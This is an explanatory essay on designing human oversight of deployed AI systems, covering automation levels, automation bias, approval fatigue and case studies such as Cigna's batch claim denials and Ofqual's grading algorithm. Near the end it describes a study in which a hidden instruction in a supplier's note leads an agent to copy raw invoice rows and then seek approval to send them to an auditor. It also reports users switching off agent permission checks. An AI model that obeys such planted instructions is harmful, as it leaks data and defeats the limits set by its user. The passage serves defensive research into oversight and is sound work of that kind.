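# Designing human oversight of deployed AI systems: who decides what, and when autonomy is widened or cut back

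## What human oversight of a running AI system means

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system while it runs, judging what it produces or does, and changing or stopping it when necessary. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies oversee systems that score loan applications, read scans or assess benefit claims. Software firms oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The organisation that uses a system is the deployer, and the organisation that built it is the provider; sometimes one company is both. The deployer does much of the design work, deciding who receives the system's output and what that person may do about it.

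The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" only if that involvement improves the decisions. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must give the person a means to intervene, and the person must have the information needed to judge the output. The person must also have agency, which means being able in practice to override the system (to replace or reject its output). Finally, the person must have "fitting intentions", which means wanting to reduce the risk rather than, for example, just finish the work quickly. If a clerk's screen shows only the word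 "refuse" and an OK button, the first two conditions are not met.

### How oversight differs from testing

Testing before release checks a system on cases chosen in advance, while oversight deals with cases as they arrive. Suppose an insurer tests its new system on 5,000 old claims and the system gets 97% of them right. That result is useful, but it doesn't show which new claims the system will get wrong. Some new claims may also be edge cases that neither the rules nor the training data anticipated, so someone has to judge what should happen.

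The EDPS treats the two as complements and warns deployers against counting on reviewers to make up for a poor system. Testing cannot replace reviewers either, at least for agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to be flexible across uses, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. They add that testing behaviour over many steps costs far more than testing single answers, and that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage.

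### In the loop and on the loop

An email program that drafts a reply and waits for its owner to press "send" has a human in the loop, because a person must approve the output before it takes effect. A car on adaptive cruise control has a human on the loop. The car keeps its speed and distance by itself while the driver watches the road and can brake at any moment.

If the person does nothing, an email that needs a human in the loop stays in the drafts folder, while a car with a human on the loop keeps driving. Having a human in the loop guarantees only a pause, because an inattentive approver can still press "send". Some people also use the term more broadly. Mitchell and colleagues apply "human in the loop" to any active part that people take in a system's operation, including giving feedback and labelling data. A deployer who promises a human in the loop should therefore say whether any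 action waits for that person's approval.

### Case, rule and scope decisions

An insurer might use an AI system to assess water damage claims. The system reads the claim form, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, and works out whether to pay. A **case decision** is a decision about a single output or action, such as whether to pay one customer £2,400 for a ruined kitchen floor.

Somebody at the insurer also decided that every claim above £5,000 goes to a human assessor, and that reporting a leak more than 14 days after it happened counts against the customer. These are **rule decisions**, and each one governs thousands of claims, most of which no person will look at.

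A **scope decision** sets what the system may do without approval. The insurer makes one when it first lets the system pay smaller claims by itself, when it withdraws that permission, and when it switches the system off because a storm has brought in claims unlike any the system has handled.

These decisions need different people with different information. An assessor who opens one late claim can see that the customer was in hospital, and pay it. The same assessor is unlikely to notice that the 14-day rule is hurting owners of holiday homes across the country, because that pattern appears only in the totals, and probably has no power to change the rule. Changing a rule can also change the system's scope. If a manager raises the £5,000 threshold to £50,000, almost every claim goes through without a person reviewing it, so it is safer to treat the change as a scope decision. The phrase "a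 person is always in charge" tells a customer little because it could describe any of these arrangements.

### Autonomy belongs to the deployment

The insurer could change how much autonomy the model has without changing the model itself. With read-only access to the files, the model can only advise. With access to the payment system and a £500 cap, it can settle small claims alone. If the insurer removes the cap and the accounts department's daily check, the model has a great deal of autonomy.

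Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They describe five roles for the user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it can still be highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with no one watching.

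Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agrees that the model is only partly responsible but spreads the responsibility more widely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" and attributes it to the model, the user and the product together. The evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. A deployer that leaves such settings to its staff gives them part of the scope decision, whether it means to or not.

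### Levels of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how control is divided between a person and an automated system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built the scale into a framework for deciding what to automate and how far.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
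| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

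Level 5 puts a person in the loop. Levels 6 and 7 put the person on the loop, though level 7 does so only if there is still something left to correct. From level 8 upwards, people have to look for problems themselves.

The main addition in 2000 was to apply the scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The insurer might let its system fetch weather records and policy documents unsupervised, let it flag odd photographs, allow it only to suggest a payout, and leave the payment itself to a clerk. A single number for the whole system would hide these differences. Critics also object that the one-dimensional list implies that more automation means less human control, when a good design can sometimes increase both.

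Parasuraman and colleagues start by observing that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Three of those changes matter especially for oversight.

### What supervising a machine does to people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, an assessor reads "refuse: damage predates policy" and passes over the dated photograph that contradicts it. The bias can also lead a reviewer to skip a check because the system raised no flag. The EDPS attributes it partly to the system's apparent expertise, which most influences people who feel unqualified to challenge the system. Mitchell and colleagues mention a related effect, anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. When a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the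 decision is in effect automated, even though a person signed it. Wagner (2019) coined the term "quasi-automation" for this.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many approval requests. It can affect even someone who does not trust the system much. If 199 requests out of 200 are harmless, clicking "approve" becomes a habit, and the person spends the same half-second on the one that isn't. A deployer can therefore weaken its oversight by adding approval requests, because each one uses some of the reviewer's limited attention even though it looks like an added safeguard.

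The third change is slower. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks, where automatic control ran the normal operation and a human operator had to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but then leave him an arbitrary collection of hard tasks that they could not work out how to automate. Meanwhile, his manual skill fades without use, and so does his knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by controlling it and seeing the results. He also lacks a feel for the plant's present state, which operators of manual plants got by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Monitoring is no easier than taking over. The company installs the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions,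 which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument largely applies to the insurer too. Its assessors learned what an ordinary claim looks like by handling thousands of them. Once the system handles those claims, current assessors can still rely on that experience, but new ones won't gain it.

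Unlike Bainbridge, Norman, in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames poor design, above all automation that gives people too little feedback while it works. On that view, better displays would fix much of the problem. Bainbridge would accept part of this, since she discusses displays and alarms at length, but she doubts that an operator will keep watching any display if the computer almost never fails. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take her term "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem bigger, and they apply the idea to their own discipline and its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation.

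### Why agents change the problem

Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A conventional decision system produces only one output per case, but an agent settling a water-damage claim might open the policy, query a weather database, email the plumber, correct an address in the customer's file and order the payment. The person who assigned the task may see only a final summary.

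Such systems are now common in large companies. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) cautions that these figures come from 1,719 respondents in 97 countries and are not a count of all firms.

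The first difficulty is the number of steps an agent takes. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce intermediate actions faster than a user can meaningfully review them, and that a mistake in one step cascades through later ones. The user is also trying to supervise the agent while getting a job done. Most stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

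A person can correct a wrong score on a screen, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has since read or deleting a file that had no backup. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would take one or two irreversible actions daily, though these actions are surely not spread evenly across agents. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, a figure best read as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones.

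Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response is adequate for a process that can fail within seconds, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For an AI agent's irreversible actions, the equivalent is a block or a compulsory pause before the action, because a person watching with a stop button will usually act too late.

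Researchers disagree about how much monitoring can achieve for the remaining actions. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users, even though they also approved more actions automatically. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring, and it argues that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its researchers note that software is unusually easy to test and review. Mitchell and colleagues are much less hopeful because they think long use of such systems erodes the skills that monitoring requires. The interruption rates can't settle the disagreement, since they don't include the errors that users missed. Users' reasons for interrupting also call for some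 caution, as the two most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

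## Why a promise to keep a human in the loop often fails

A person who signs off an AI system's output can do only as much as the job allows. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that we may fairly hold such a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The EDPS adds that people can use their power to override a system only if they don't fear what their employer will do afterwards. Together these points refine the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues into five that a deployer can check for each reviewer:

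- information: the reviewer sees the evidence in the case as well as the system's answer;
- time: the reviewer can read that evidence and think about it, at the rate at which cases actually arrive;
- competence: the reviewer could judge the case without the system, and knows where the system tends to go wrong;
- authority: the reviewer can change or stop the outcome without first persuading someone else;
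- no penalty for disagreeing: an override does not cost the reviewer a target, a bonus or a manager's goodwill.

One missing condition can spoil the whole review. An excellent doctor with one second per case will still miss errors.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a health insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, employs "medical directors" for this work. Customers suing the company allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that its policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary.

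In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's medical directors were denying claims without opening the patients' files. A computer flagged claims that did not match PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..." Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

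These doctors had the training to judge a claim and, officially, the authority to pay it, but they lacked the patient's file and the time to read it. Cigna also sent each of them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them little reason to slow down.

One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although nobody could have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% would appeal.

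Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A matching list is much simpler than most AI systems, but a doctor who doesn't open the file can't check the result of either.

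On 31 March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case against Cigna but let some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go ahead. Courthouse News reported that the judge relied on Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, so the promise of human review is now part of the case against the company. No court has yet decided whether the reviews were unlawful. In an August *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still asking for more time to gather evidence.

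### Ofqual's advisers

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, standardised GCSE and A-level grades with an algorithm that relied partly on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered most.

Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied its grading algorithm, according to the EDPS, though the group might have reassured the public that independent people were watching. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The outcome was a public revolt, and four days after the A-level results came out, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and let students have their teachers' grades instead.

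The problem came from a rule that used a school's history to grade this year's students. Reviewing one student's file could at best have helped that student, so the advisers needed authority over the rule. They had none, and their advice could make a difference only if Ofqual chose to take it.

### Advice that became the decision

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced its Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. The force left the final decision to its officers, who could charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and observers worried that its recommendation had in effect become the decision.

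This is weaker evidence than the Cigna records because the EDPS gives no figures for how often officers overrode HART, and officers would also have agreed with it often if it was usually right. Telling deference from honest agreement requires measuring how many known errors the officers catch. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a clearer case from London, where researchers watched police use live facial recognition. The officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

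People can also defer to a system because they lack the competence to judge its output. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a score called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly had too little training to interpret the score, and some followed it without evaluating it.

Other reviewers know enough to disagree with the system but have good reason not to. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices that staff were supposed to validate. Management set targets for how many notices to process, and many employees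 processed them without properly reviewing them.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The AI system's role in the strike is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did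 not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

All of these statements could be true at once. A person can approve every target and still kill children if the map is out of date. The campaign averaged one target every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel and prepared targets in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Amodei's statement covers only whether a human made the final decision. To judge whether human control was real, outsiders would also need to know who approved the strike, how old that person's information was, and whether the warnings reached that person.

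### How a person and a machine can make each other worse

Policymakers often add a person to an automated process expecting to combine human understanding of context with the machine's speed and consistency. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work. The lists leave out how the person and the machine affect each other. A slow reviewer can make the whole process slow, and a prejudiced reviewer can make it inconsistent. The machine's pace and rigidity can also prevent the reviewer from considering context, which was the reason for adding one.

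The collision of the American destroyer USS *John McCain* in August 2017 shows how an override can cause harm. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and allowed sailors to transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed the mix-up. The ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had the authority to override the system, but he didn't know enough about manual mode to do so safely.

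Crootof and colleagues also complain that policymakers rarely explain what the person is for. They list nine possible roles: correcting the system's output, taking over when it breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected, carrying liability, serving as proof that somebody has done something, slowing the process down, preserving a human job, and linking the system to its users. A clerk who never finds an error may still be good at slowing the process down, but has failed if the deployer wanted errors corrected. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop serve mainly as proof that somebody has done something, and Cigna's batch signatures look like an example.

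### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its reputation.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. One pushed the nose down while the other pulled it up. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to react and gave less attention to Airbus, which already knew about the icing problem and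 had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish finds the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The driver carries some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone. But Uber had given her the job that Bainbridge warned about, watching a machine that seldom fails.

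Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had months to trace the fault before the story broke. She expects operators to be blamed mostly in the first days after a highly publicised accident in which somebody visible was at the controls. Her subject is public perception more than legal liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures often lie outside the reviewer's control and that the law should avoid "scapegoating" the reviewer.

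### Green's case for institutional oversight

After examining 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on government algorithms from around the world, Green argues that requiring a human reviewer may do harm if reviewers often fail and then take the blame. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction that an agency can get around by adding a token human step. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

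Green objects that, according to most research, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers tend to accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and explaining a system's output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. He also argues that because the policies appear to solve the problem, they give officials a reason to adopt systems they should have rejected, and that they shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who use it.

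One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to change some, all the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

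In another case, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the human operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had certainly done a poor job, but he had not made the decision to buy the system.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they become. For other uses, the agency would have to show how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could largely decide matters that follow fixed rules, but an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that call for discretion.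 If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to test whether they can, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it, and keep monitoring those staff after launch.

The public or an elected body then reviews the justification and can refuse permission. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

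The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. It is harder to apply to a company like Cigna, which has no city council to approve its software, and Green concedes that the problem of getting the public to take a real part remains unsolved. Many systems would also still need reviewers, who would still need information and time, among other things.

### Does a weak check still beat none?

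One can object to Green that even a poor reviewer catches some errors. The best evidence for this comes from Michigan's unemployment agency. Its system, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they did not answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

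Still, a process that gets 44% of its fraud accusations wrong is unacceptable, and this one did so with a person reviewing every case. Some human checks also make decisions worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is more doubtful of human reviewers than Green is. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers keep requiring a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works in fields such as health care, transport and finance.

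Whether a weak human check helps depends on what would happen without it. If the system would run anyway, as in Michigan, a weak reviewer is probably better than nobody. But sometimes the system can run only because there is a reviewer. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It then considered adding the test to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would reject more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Where state law required a doctor's review, the quick signature made such denials practical. Without it, Cigna would have had to pay the claims or hire many more doctors to read the files. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, defends it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse, but a patient with a valid claim was worse off with this weak check than with no check.

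A deployer can reasonably keep a weak check on a system that is already running while it builds a better check, but it shouldn't count a weak check as a reason to launch a system.

### Being heard by a person

Another reply to Green is that many people feel treated as objects when a machine decides something important about them, and they want a human to listen, regardless of error rates. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this view. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. In the weaker version, which they find more palatable, human decision-makers are valuable for what they do, such as considering individual circumstances or giving someone a chance to contest the result. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more.

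This is a good reason to keep people in authority even where a machine makes fewer mistakes. It does little to justify the usual kind of loop, though, because an approver who clicks through fifty cases in ten seconds isn't listening to anybody. A right of appeal isn't enough by itself either. Green points out that it leaves the work to people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. A deployer that takes this value seriously would give people someone they can easily reach, who will hear their side and can change the outcome.

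### Signs of a vague commitment

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgment, and asks whether officials are there to interpret a system's outputs or merely to ratify them. A published commitment to human oversight probably promises no more than presence if the deployer:

- says that a person is "involved" without naming a decision that waits for that person;
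- calls the review "meaningful" and leaves it at that;
- does not disclose how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, or what they see besides the system's answer;
- appoints advisers but nobody who has to act on their advice;
- tracks how fast reviewers work, but not how often they disagree with the system or what happens to them when they do;
- makes the reviewer answer for mistakes, and nobody answer for choosing the system.

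## Deciding which decisions need a person

To determine which decisions need a person, a deployer first needs to list every decision that shapes what the system does, from initial design to shutdown, and label each one as a case, rule or scope decision. It then asks the same five questions about each decision and records who makes it, when and why.

A hypothetical city council receives 40,000 applications for housing benefit a year. It wants an AI system to read each one, compare it with tax and payroll records, and calculate how much to pay.

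### Making the list

The easiest way to begin is to follow one application from arrival to payment and note each point where the result could have been different. These points are the case decisions. Most of them depend on a criterion, a data source or a cut-off that somebody chose earlier, and those choices are the rule decisions. The scope decisions come from asking, at each point, who allowed the system to act by itself and who could withdraw that permission.

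The list should include decisions on which the system only advises. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the country's rules to partial automation, even where an officer makes the final decision. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends defining oversight separately for each system, even when two systems are technically similar, and putting the requirements into the design or procurement documents. A council that asks for a pause button only after signing the contract may have to pay extra for it.

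### Why rule and scope decisions go missing

A decision on an applicant's case sits in somebody's queue until they deal with it, but the question of what counts as income isn't in anyone's queue. An analyst may settle it in an afternoon while configuring the software, or the supplier may have settled it years ago in a default setting.

Suppose the default counts a one-off gift from a relative as monthly income, and 2% of applicants have received one. The council then underpays 800 households a year. A caseworker who checks one of those files will probably find nothing wrong, because the system applied its rule correctly.

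Some people who use AI agents also leave such decisions to others. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. Some developers spent a lot of time setting limits on their agents, such as lists of things an agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings. One used an agent set up by another team and could only guess who had chosen its model.

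Users can also make a scope decision just to get rid of a prompt. Clicking "don't ask again" takes a second, but it may govern every command the agent runs for the next year. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions that can change or delete files) run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. The same source found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands.

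### Five questions for each decision

1. Can the deployer reverse the effect?
2. Does the case require someone to interpret a rule or weigh values?
3. Does law or legitimacy require a person who answers for the decision?
4. Could a person find out something that the system doesn't know?
5. Is there time for a person to act?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sorts federal departments' decisions into four levels of impact. Level I effects are usually reversible and brief, and level II effects are likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III effects can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing, and level IV effects are irreversible and perpetual. A system may make decisions at levels I and II without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

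Whether a decision can be reversed depends on whose position you consider. The council can pay a missing £600 in March, but that doesn't help a tenant whose landlord evicted them in February. Human review also has to happen before the decision takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent asking a person only after it has done something irreversible as "notification rather than control".

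The second question identifies words such as "household" or "good reason", whose meaning can't be settled from the records. For example, a nephew who sleeps on the sofa four nights a week may or may not belong to the household. A caseworker can decide this if it comes up once, but if it comes up every week, the person responsible for the council's rules should write one to cover it, because otherwise different caseworkers will give different answers.

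The third question applies to whole systems as well as individual cases. Under the Canadian directive, a department's most senior official must approve the operation of a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve a level IV system. Even where no law requires it, people may reasonably expect the decision to let a machine judge their rent to be made by someone they can question or vote out.

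A person adds most where they can get information the system did not have, for example by phoning an employer or asking the tenant. A reviewer who sees only the data the system used may still notice a mistake, but adds much less.

Bainbridge's conclusion applies when a person has no time to act: the deployer has to decide in advance, by setting a rule or a block, or keep the system away from that task.

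Together, the answers usually show whether the system or a person should decide. If the effect is easy to reverse and the middle three answers are all "no", the system can decide the case while somebody monitors the totals. If the effect is hard to reverse or one of those answers is a clear "yes", a person should decide, provided there is time. Applied strictly, though, these questions could justify human involvement in nearly every decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, warns that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The escalation threshold sets how high the stakes or the uncertainty must be.

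### The housing-benefit system

The council's inventory might look like this.

| Decision | Kind | Who decides | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the system, and for what | Scope | Elected councillors | Before purchase | Residents can vote them out |
| What counts as income | Rule | Benefits policy manager | Before launch, then yearly | It interprets the law for every applicant |
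| Which applications go to a caseworker | Rule | Benefits policy manager | Before launch, then monthly | It determines which errors a person can see |
| Pay in full when all records match | Case | The system; the policy manager answers for it | Same day | The council can correct a small error next month |
| Resolve conflicting income records | Case | Caseworker | Before any decision | A phone call may settle what the records can't |
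| Assess hardship without documents | Case | Senior caseworker | Within two working days | It takes discretion and facts from outside the file |
| Refuse, reduce or end a benefit | Case | Caseworker | Before the letter goes out | The tenant may lose their home |
| Decide an appeal | Case | An officer new to the case | Within 14 days, while existing payments continue | The first decision-maker may defend the mistake |
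| Let the system handle more kinds of application | Scope | Director of housing | After a trial | One approval affects thousands of tenants |
| Suspend automatic decisions | Scope | Duty manager | At any hour, without further permission | Errors pile up while people wait |
| Retire the system | Scope | Director of housing | Before the contract ends | Staff must take over open applications |

Two of these rows deal with edge cases. In the first, a tenant's tax record shows earnings of £1,900 a month, but her latest payslip shows £1,150. She may have lost a second job in spring or left one out of her application. The system could calculate which explanation is more common among people like her, but not which is true of her. A caseworker can find out by ringing the second employer. If caseworkers make forty such calls in a month and the job has ended every time, they should tell the policy manager,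 who can change how the system treats old tax records.

The other tenant has left a violent partner with one bag and has no tenancy agreement or bank statements. Without these documents, the tenant looks much like someone with no need in the data. A senior caseworker can accept a letter from a refuge, or believe the tenant's own account and make an emergency payment. But the system may never refer the case, because incomplete forms are common. The tenant therefore needs a way to reach a person without going through the system, such as a phone number on the first page of the form.

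### Approving actions, plans, boundaries or results

When a task needs a person, the deployer must also choose what that person approves. An agent that chases missing documents for the council might send emails, open files and update records dozens of times for a single application. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds products and proposals in which people approve single actions, batches of actions, whole plans or a wider set of permissions. People can also wait and judge the finished result.

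Even if a person approves every action, they may miss something that the user has forbidden, because the action that completes it can look harmless. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

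The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth version added one sentence stating the combined consequence, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, and approvals fell to 24.2%. The last improvement is uncertain because its statistical interval includes zero. People also took longer to decide with the better prompts, with a median of 33 seconds per decision for the fourth version against 16 for the conventional one, so a deployer can use them only for a small number of actions.

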